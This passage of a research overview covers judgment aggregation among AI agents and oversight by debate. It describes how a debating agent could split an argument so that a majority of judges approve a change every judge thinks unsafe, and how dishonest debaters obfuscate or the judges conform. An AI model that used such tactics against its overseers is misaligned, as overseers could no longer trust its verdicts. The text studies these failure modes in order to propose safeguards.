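Claim tracking does not show which claims influenced the conclusion, because agents can repeat a claim in every message without it making a difference, and may never again mention one that changed an agent's mind. The results also depend on language models to split and match the claims. The agreement measure's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 across three small datasets, but the researchers did not check their other measures against human ratings.

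### Voting on which arguments stand

Researchers studied how to combine opinions about arguments long before they had language models to test. In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014), some arguments attack others, and each member labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. A member's labels are consistent if the member accepts an argument exactly when they reject all its attackers, rejects an argument exactly when they accept at least one of its attackers, and labels all other arguments undecided.

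Suppose three agents consider the argument that a company should release a program. The three objections are that the program is insecure, that it is too slow, and that it breaches a license. Each objection and its rebuttal attack each other, so an agent can reasonably accept either one. Each agent accepts a different objection, so all three reject the release. If the group gives each argument its most common label, it rejects every objection by two votes to one and rejects the release by three to none. These labels do not fit together, because the group has rejected every reason it had for rejecting the release.

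The 2014 work shows that this way of voting does not guarantee labels that fit together. The method also handles ties badly, and ties are common with three labels because three agents may each choose a different one. The work proves several impossibility results for other rules and lists arrangements of arguments for which voting on each argument succeeds.

Caminada and Pigozzi instead require that every member be able to defend the group's decision, so the group may never accept an argument that a member rejects, or reject one that a member accepts. In the software example, the group must leave all three objections undecided because the agents disagree about each of them. An argument whose only attackers are undecided must also be undecided, so the group reaches no decision on the release, although all three agents reject it. This rule prevents the group from accepting a conclusion that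 every member rejects, but it also keeps the group from adopting a shared opinion when its members hold it for different reasons.

### Who chose the rule

A record can include the aggregation rule only if somebody chose one. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) studied what happens when a language model has to combine people's preferences without being told how. In one case, two users rated five options.

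| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, but D is better for the less satisfied user. When Du asked models to choose a reasonable way to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

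All three models could apply either rule. When Du told them which one to use, they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials. But their choices differed when they had to decide for themselves. The table shows how often they recommended the option with the highest total in 600 cases with randomly generated ratings and 600 with real film ratings. In nearly all the other cases, they recommended the option that was better for the less satisfied user.

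| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, no mention of a rule | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, model asked to choose a rule | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, no mention of a rule | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model asked to choose a rule | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The same model also sometimes changed its recommendation when Du repeated an identical request. GPT did so in 8 percent of cases, Qwen in 10 percent and Claude in 20 percent.

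If nobody mentioned a rule for weighing the users' preferences, the models nearly always recommended an option without first asking for one. When the users said they wanted to choose the rule themselves, the models explained the alternatives and asked which to use in all but one of 3,600 responses. The models still usually made a recommendation when both users had the same favorite, so they had not simply become reluctant to answer.

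In Du's study, models combined two users' preference ratings, not the judgments of other agents. But an agent that writes a group's final report must also choose how to combine members' judgments whenever they disagree. Asking the agent afterwards which rule it used is unreliable. Du cites earlier research in which models' explanations did not clearly match their recommendations, and a recommendation can fit a rule that the model did not follow. It is safer for the designer to state the rule in advance and have an ordinary program apply it.

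### Whether the group has a view of its own

If no member supports c, it is unclear whose view c is. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgment on a question cannot generally depend only on its members' judgments on that question. In the three-agent profile, for example, all three agents reject c, but the premise-based procedure accepts it. If they had also rejected every premise, the procedure would have rejected c, even though their judgments on c would have been the same.

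Pettit uses this gap to argue that some groups have minds of their own. The argument runs as follows.

1. A group with a common purpose must make judgments about how to pursue it.
2. Over time, it builds up a record of past judgments.
3. Sooner or later, those judgments leave only one consistent answer to a new question.
4. A majority may reject that answer even though every member is consistent. The group must then either follow its members or stay consistent.
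5. A group that contradicts itself cannot pursue its purpose effectively, and nobody will take it seriously.
6. The group must therefore sometimes adopt an answer that most or all of its members reject.
7. A group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way, and acts on them, has views of its own.

Pettit's example is a political party that votes against higher taxes in March and for more defense spending in June. In September, it must decide whether to increase other spending.

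| | Raise taxes? | Raise defense spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No |
| Member B | No | No | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable budget, but the majority wants to spend more on everything without raising taxes. To be consistent with its earlier votes, the party must reject the extra spending that two of its three members favor.

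The first two steps fit a team of AI agents that works on a long project and stores its decisions in a shared memory, but not a panel that answers one question and then shuts down. The third step requires connected questions, so it would rarely apply to a team that reviews unrelated programs. The fourth step may not happen, because if the members line up from most lenient to strictest on every question, their majority answers are consistent and the conflict never arises.

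The sixth step leaves open which answer the group should change. The party could also stay consistent by breaking its promise on taxes, although a majority opposes that too. Pettit accepts that groups may occasionally revise an earlier decision, but argues that nobody could rely on a group that always gave up its past commitments. This argument is persuasive for a party that has made promises to voters, but weaker for AI agents, which can often reopen an old decision easily if nobody has acted on it yet.

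The most basic objection to the last step comes from the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that talk of a group's beliefs is only a way of talking about its members' beliefs. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. Pettit replies that this cannot be right for the employees who each oppose giving up a pay raise but whose votes on the reasons commit the group to doing so. The group has decided to give up the raise, and that decision cannot summarize its members' opinions because no member agrees with it.

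This reply defeats Quinton's version of the objection, but a critic can still make a simpler one, that the rule produced a "yes" and nothing more needs explaining. Pettit accepts that the members' judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure together fix the group's judgments. The two sides therefore agree on the facts and disagree about whether it helps to describe the group as having a view.

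That description adds little for a single vote, because the members' answers and the rule already explain the result. It is more useful for a group whose past decisions constrain its later ones. If the party is consistent, someone who knew how it voted in March and June could predict its decision in September without knowing what any member thought about other spending. This prediction assumes that members vote sincerely. If they misreport their opinions to get the outcome they want, the group's decisions may reflect their wishes more than any view of its own.

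### Who answers for the conclusion

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* distinguishes two meanings of "responsibility gap". In one, whoever would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as is often said of AI systems. In the other, the procedure is designed so that no single participant can be held accountable for the group's decision. A panel of AI agents can create both kinds of gap at once. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, uses a version of the pay-raise vote to show how a decision can conflict with what every member wanted. Each employee can truthfully say they opposed the outcome and voted honestly on each point.

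Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, a procedure that does not make one member a dictator can guarantee that somebody is responsible only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people answer for different features of the outcome. In the three-agent profile, A and B could answer for p, A and C for q, and B and C for r, but none of them would answer for accepting all three together.

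It is hard to hold the individual agents responsible for c. Each could have blocked it by changing one "yes" to "no", but only by misreporting a premise it believed, and a designer who asks for honest answers can hardly blame the agents for giving them. Holding the group responsible is no easier. For Pettit, a group counts as a person only if others can hold it to its past judgments and expect it to justify or correct them. Unlike a company or a political party, a panel of agents that shuts down after each answer cannot meet this standard, and it has no money to compensate anyone it harms.

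Responsibility may also lie with the people who built the panel and the people who use it. The designer chooses the premises and the rule, and decides whether to ask the agents what they think of the conclusion, c. Legal scholars and philosophers have known for decades that voting on premises can overrule every member, and checking for this takes only one more question per agent. A designer who omits that question bears much of the responsibility when nobody notices that every agent rejects c. So does one who lets a model choose the rule without telling the user.

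The deployer, the organization that uses the panel, decides which cases to give it and whether to act on the results. If the record shows that all three agents rejected c and the deployer acts on the panel's conclusion anyway, that decision is the deployer's. It may be a good decision if the agents are highly reliable on the premises. But a deployer who never had access to the agents' separate answers could not have known it faced this choice.

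The European Union's AI Act requires logging and traceability for high-risk systems, along with risk management and human oversight, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note. If a log stored only the panel's final verdicts, an investigator could not tell from it that every agent had rejected one of those verdicts.

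## What this means for oversight by debate

People who supervise an AI system may be unable to check its answers because the work is too long or requires knowledge they lack. Debate is one proposed solution. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the winner.

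"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only whether the passport would arrive in time, rather than compare every destination.

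Oversight by debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, agents win by telling the truth convincingly. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

Debate can also break a large claim into subclaims. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and its opponent thinks the figure is wrong. The agent must give a count for each half of the range, and the opponent picks the count it considers wrong. After about 20 steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. In theory, a judge who can check only short computations could settle any question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

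*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that multi-agent debate and oversight debate have different aims. In multi-agent debate, the agents try to reach a good joint answer, so an agent that adopts a better one helps the group, whereas in oversight debate an agent that abandons its argument loses. The result of oversight debate is the judge's verdict, which a single judge who decides the whole question endorses. A conclusion that nobody endorses can arise only when a program combines several verdicts or when a debater is itself a group.

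### Where aggregation enters

Irving and colleagues suggest replacing the single judge with a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, because a person who already believes a false statement may ignore any argument against it.

Separate debates can also settle separate subclaims, and a program can combine the results. The original game follows only one line of argument, and Irving and colleagues worry that many judgments require weighing several. They suggest that one agent summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They are unsure whether this works in general, though it does when the considerations can simply be added together.

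Each debater can be a team. Irving and colleagues consider using a different agent for each statement, so that a later agent has no motive to defend an earlier one's lie. A designer could also let a team vote on its answer before the debate, but if the team votes on premises, it may argue for a conclusion that all its members reject. The debate could expose the mistake, since the opponent needs to find only one flaw. But if the trained system later answers without a debate, it will have no opponent to check for the mistake.

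### A panel that approves what every judge rejects

Suppose an agent proposes a change to a program and argues that the change is safe because it passes the tests (p), exposes no private data (q) and is easy to undo (r). The change is safe only if all three claims are true. After hearing the arguments, judge A doubts r, judge B doubts q and judge C doubts p. The opponent may challenge one of the three claims, and the judges decide by majority.

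| Part the opponent challenges | Judges who side with the opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p | C | The proposal wins, two to one |
| q | B | The proposal wins, two to one |
| r | A | The proposal wins, two to one |

The opponent loses whichever part it challenges, even though every judge thinks the change is unsafe. It could have won before any one of these judges alone by challenging the part that judge doubts.

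Using one judge per subclaim does not solve the problem. If a program randomly assigns each judge a different subclaim, there is a one-in-three chance that no judge receives the one they doubt. All three subclaims then pass, and the panel approves the change.

The approval could still be correct if the judges are independent and reliable enough, as the earlier calculation showed. But that calculation assumes the pattern of votes arises by chance. Here, the proposing agent chooses how to divide its argument, and training rewards it for winning. It could learn to divide weak arguments so that different judges doubt different parts, which would make a two-to-one vote much weaker evidence. This is an inference from the rules of the game, and none of the experiments below test it.

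Requiring unanimous support for each part would let the opponent win in this example, but it would also give every judge a veto. If judges are independently right 90 percent of the time, an opponent that can predict their mistakes could defeat 61 percent of sound proposals, compared with 8 percent under majority voting.

If the judges voted directly on whether the change is safe, they would reject it three to none. But the debate divided that question into parts because it was too hard for them to answer.

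### Probabilities over subclaims

Dividing a claim into subclaims creates another difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to persuade a judge that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. At least one of these subclaims is false, but the honest debater does not know which to challenge.

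*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest agent needs only moderate computation, even against a dishonest one that uses vastly more. These debates avoid obfuscation by having the agents write out the complete argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to subclaims but gives the two agents different jobs.

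1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. On average, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its old one in the direction the prover named, and loses if they contradict it in the opposite direction.
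5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. At the last level, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. If it knows that exactly one of ten subclaims is false but not which one, it can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. A prover that also doesn't know which one is false cannot show that any of these estimates is unreasonable.

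Giving probabilities to whole combinations also avoids the error in the three-judge example. The estimator can give a one-third probability to each of the three combinations in which exactly one of p, q and r is false. Each part then has a two-thirds chance of being true, but the claim that all three are true has zero probability. Majority votes on the separate parts lose this information. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, from eight with three subclaims to more than a million with 20, so the method suits only a small number of subclaims at each level.

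The honest prover also needs an argument that is not too sensitive to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a division of a claim ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the resulting conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε. For a conclusion that requires three true premises, ρ is 3, so a 5 percent chance of error on each premise means at most a 15 percent chance of error on the conclusion. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is

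1 / ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ = 3 and four levels, this is 1/243, so training might need many debates to detect the difference between honest and dishonest answers. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 revision corrects by redefining stability. The result is a theorem about average rewards, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training experiments with language models to future work.

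Prover-estimator debate removes the inconsistency as long as there is one estimator and one source of human judgment. The problem returns if a panel supplies the human judgment by majority vote on each claim. In the three-judge example, the panel would accept p, q and r by two votes to one, so the protocol would treat all three as true. The prover would get the most reward by claiming that the change is safe, and the estimator would do best by predicting the panel's votes. Training would therefore move both agents toward a conclusion that every judge rejects. The problem can also return if the estimator is a team and a program averages its members' probabilities for each subclaim separately. Averaging their probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims would avoid this, as with the pooling methods in the earlier section on procedures.

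### Debate as a source of rewards

Experiments have mostly tested simpler debates, in which one judge decides whether an answer is correct. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, human and AI judges reached more accurate verdicts under debate than under consultancy when the experimenters assigned the adviser a wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

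Elasky and colleagues made the comparison harder for debate by letting the adviser defend its own answer. The adviser, a strong model, solved 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and argued for its solutions. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. A training program could use these verdicts to reward the stronger model for answers judged correct.

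The table shows how much the critic changed the quality of the verdicts, in percentage points of a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with a critic | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
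| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained clear. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

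In the pairs that benefited, one critique was enough, and further rounds of argument left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged. The study measured the labels but did not train a model on them, so it does not show that debate produces a better-behaved system. It also used tasks with known answers, but oversight by debate is most needed when nobody can check the answer.

### Advisers that try to agree

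In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two advisers cooperate instead of compete. The advisers identify the main point behind their disagreement, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The table gives average accuracy across three question sets and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

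| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Judge reads a cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| First answer of the more accurate adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, the judges were right 62.1 percent of the time when the advisers cooperated and 49.2 percent when they debated. A coin toss between the two advisers' answers would have been right half the time, so debate gave these judges almost no help in choosing between them. But always trusting the more accurate adviser would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than cooperation.

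The benefit also depended on how strong the judge was. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to check an agreed answer.

However, the judge may have done little checking. The advisers agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Such a judge offers almost no protection when both advisers settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". Both advisers may endorse the wrong answer, or one may have conceded without changing its view. Because the advisers do not answer again in private, the record cannot show which happened.

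Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest and say that a dishonest model would threaten either method. In theory, oversight debate has one advantage against dishonesty, because the honest agent may never concede and always has a reason to expose a lie. This helps little if the judge cannot tell which agent is honest, and the near-even results suggest that these judges cannot.

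### Judges that debate one another

Discussion within a panel of judges can raise or lower its accuracy. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model judged answers and then discussed their verdicts for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared the results with a majority vote without discussion on six sets of tasks. In 22 comparisons, discussion raised accuracy 15 times, lowered it six times and made no difference once. The average change was only about 0.3 percentage points, but the results varied widely.

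| | Majority vote | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging instruction-following | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, judging instruction-following | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, truthfulness questions | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general reasoning | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Gemini, the strongest model, gained on all six sets. Hu and colleagues prove that discussion beats a majority vote under certain assumptions. These include that at least one judge starts with a correct understanding and that the judges' responses are independent once that understanding is fixed. The losses suggest that real panels do not always meet these conditions. On one set of tasks, panels moved within two rounds toward being entirely right or entirely wrong. When a panel is entirely wrong, an operator has no dissent to investigate.

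Discussion can also shift scores in one direction. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked six models to grade 600 Korean essays and 700 article summaries from 1 to 5. In the main panel, one copy of a model was told to be strict and another to be lenient. The copies read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores over four rounds. A program then averaged the final scores. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference from human scores, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

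| | Essays: error | Essays: average score | Summaries: error | Summaries: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 3.49 | – | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 0.64 | 3.35 | 0.68 | 3.94 |
| Two neutral judges after discussion | 0.73 | 3.25 | 0.69 | 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judges after discussion | 0.94 | 2.90 | 0.81 | 3.83 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.97 | 2.73 | 0.88 | 3.67 |

The single judge came closest to the human scores on average. Most of the panel's extra error came from the assigned roles, since two neutral judges did nearly as well as one. The strict judge had more influence than the lenient one, and the panel's score fell well below the midpoint of the scores the two judges gave alone. Hiding the numbers from the judges made the errors larger, so the numbers were probably not the cause. The study tested only one pair of roles, and a different panel might do better.

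How close a score is to human scores also depends on which humans did the scoring. Narayanan's *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examined the collection from which Song and colleagues took their summaries. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Agreement also depends on the type of question. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five models agreed with three people 88 percent as well as the people agreed with one another on task quality, but 58 and 66 percent as well on two more subjective scales. Agreement among AI judges is therefore a poor substitute for human agreement on subjective questions.

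### Four safeguards

The table separates what experiments have tested from what only follows from theory or from related results.

| Safeguard | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Private verdicts before discussion | Early verdicts preserve disagreement that a second look or discussion removes | They would reveal when a panel's final verdict had no initial support |
| Preserved dissent | Close votes signal likely errors, and groups gain more when agents voice dissent | Reporting dissent would improve an operator's decisions |
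| A procedure fixed in advance | Debaters that must commit to a claim find it harder to lie | Fixing the panel's voting rule would prevent an operator from choosing the verdict |
| A flag when all judges reject the derived verdict | Nothing in these experiments | It would catch unanimous rejection |

### Private verdicts and preserved dissent

The best evidence for collecting private verdicts before discussion comes from Shu (2026), *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Seven AI judges from different companies decided whether programs were correct, then read one another's verdicts and reasons. For the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. These programs were easier than average, because judges often failed to give a readable verdict on disputed ones.

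Asking the judges to look again without showing them any other verdicts still produced about 80 percent of the rise in unanimity, so peer pressure was not the only cause. An operator should therefore record each judge's first answer before asking for a second. In oversight by debate, the operator should record it after the judge has heard the debaters but before it hears from the other judges.

Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests for each program. Before discussion, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 replacements. After one round of discussion, it never changed the result. The 8 corrections involved only two programs, so the practical benefit was small. But they show why an outside check should come before discussion, since one vote can change a majority only when the panel is closely divided.

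Recording private verdicts requires storing one answer per judge. Judges can still discuss the case afterwards, so a panel can benefit when discussion helps, as it did for Gemini. Private verdicts do not remove the errors that copies of one model share.

Dissent is useful because it shows where errors are more likely. In the full set of 600 programs, the first majority was right 65.3 percent of the time when the panel split four to three, compared with 85.5 percent otherwise. About two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions had dissenters before discussion, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. *AURA-Eval* (2026) found a similar pattern among five judges who gave separate verdicts. When they were unanimous, they matched the reference label in 84 of 86 cases, but in 17 tied cases the best judge matched it only 64.7 percent of the time.

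Mansuri and colleagues offer a reason to encourage dissent during discussion as well. In their model, discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if the share of dissent that agents withhold is below

c* = γ / (γ + a),

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and a is the rate at which they come to believe an answer they have stated. If γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, discussion can overturn the majority only if agents withhold less than a quarter of their dissent. In their experiments, telling agents not to withhold it increased the gain from discussion.

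A debate system can preserve dissent and still follow the majority, since a four-to-three majority that is right 65 percent of the time is right more often than the minority. Shu cites work by He and colleagues in which an AI arbiter read whole debates and decided when to overrule the majority. Only 42.7 percent of its reversals were correct. A cautious program trained for the same job was right 81.2 percent of the time.

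Even a simple record of how judges voted can change how a reader interprets a result. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges looked for contradictions in privacy policies. They confirmed 32 in one collection, but only 12 of those verdicts were unanimous.

A written report needs more care, because whoever leads the discussion can influence which objections appear in it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a jury whose members give separate verdicts before they deliberate. A moderator then lists the faults they agree on and any dissenting views. The moderator cannot see the work under review, because it might then form its own opinion and silence a dissenter by never giving it a turn. The jury treats a fault as agreed if one juror raises it and nobody contests it. This rule catches faults that only one juror noticed, but it counts silence as agreement, so the final list may contain faults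 that most jurors never endorsed.

### A fixed procedure

Anyone who can choose the voting rule after seeing the votes can often choose the verdict, as in the three-judge example. The operator should therefore decide in advance who divides the claim, which votes count and how a program combines them. This recommendation follows from the conflict between the procedures, and none of the judge-panel experiments tested it.

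The closest experimental evidence concerns commitments by debaters. Irving and colleagues had an honest and a dishonest program take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program that acted as judge. With six pixels in total, the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time if its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4 percent if the opponent could win with any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 percent. Requiring a commitment made lying harder in this game, but the requirement applied only to the debaters, not to the people running the panel.

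Debaters can also exploit a fixed rule. An agent that knows each part needs two votes out of three can shape the parts to suit that rule. One response is to fix the rule but let the opponent propose its own division of the claim. If the two divisions lead to different verdicts, the operator knows that the result depends on the framing. This would require another debate, and an agent with a weak case could use the second division to create doubt about a sound answer.

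A fixed procedure can also give bad results. The strict and lenient judges followed the same instructions every time and still produced scores that were too low. Designers should test the roles and the voting rule on cases with known answers before committing to them.

### A flag for unanimous rejection

A flag would warn the operator whenever the combined verdict is "yes" but every judge would say "no". This addresses the three-judge example but is harder to use in oversight debate than in an ordinary review panel. The operator holds a debate because the judges may be unable to answer the main question, so if they all reject the answer when asked directly, they may have failed to understand it.

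A program can avoid this difficulty by deriving each judge's verdict from that judge's own opinions on the subclaims. Judge A accepts p and q but doubts r, so A's opinions imply that the change is unsafe. If B's and C's opinions also imply this, the program raises the flag. This warning is more informative than a general feeling of doubt because each judge has given a reason for rejecting the claim that the change is safe.

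The program then needs every judge's opinion on every subclaim, whereas an ordinary debate follows one path. If each claim splits into three subclaims over four levels, there are 81 points at the bottom, and a debate reaches only one of them. Checking all 81 would bring back most of the work that debate saves. The operator could instead check a random sample of debates in full. If the problem affects 2 percent of debates, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

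A flagged verdict may still be right if the judges are reliable enough, so automatically reversing every one could replace correct answers with wrong ones. The operator can instead leave flagged cases out of training. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a good one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. If the panel's verdict will decide something outside training, such as whether to deploy the program, a person should examine the three objections before anyone acts on the verdict.
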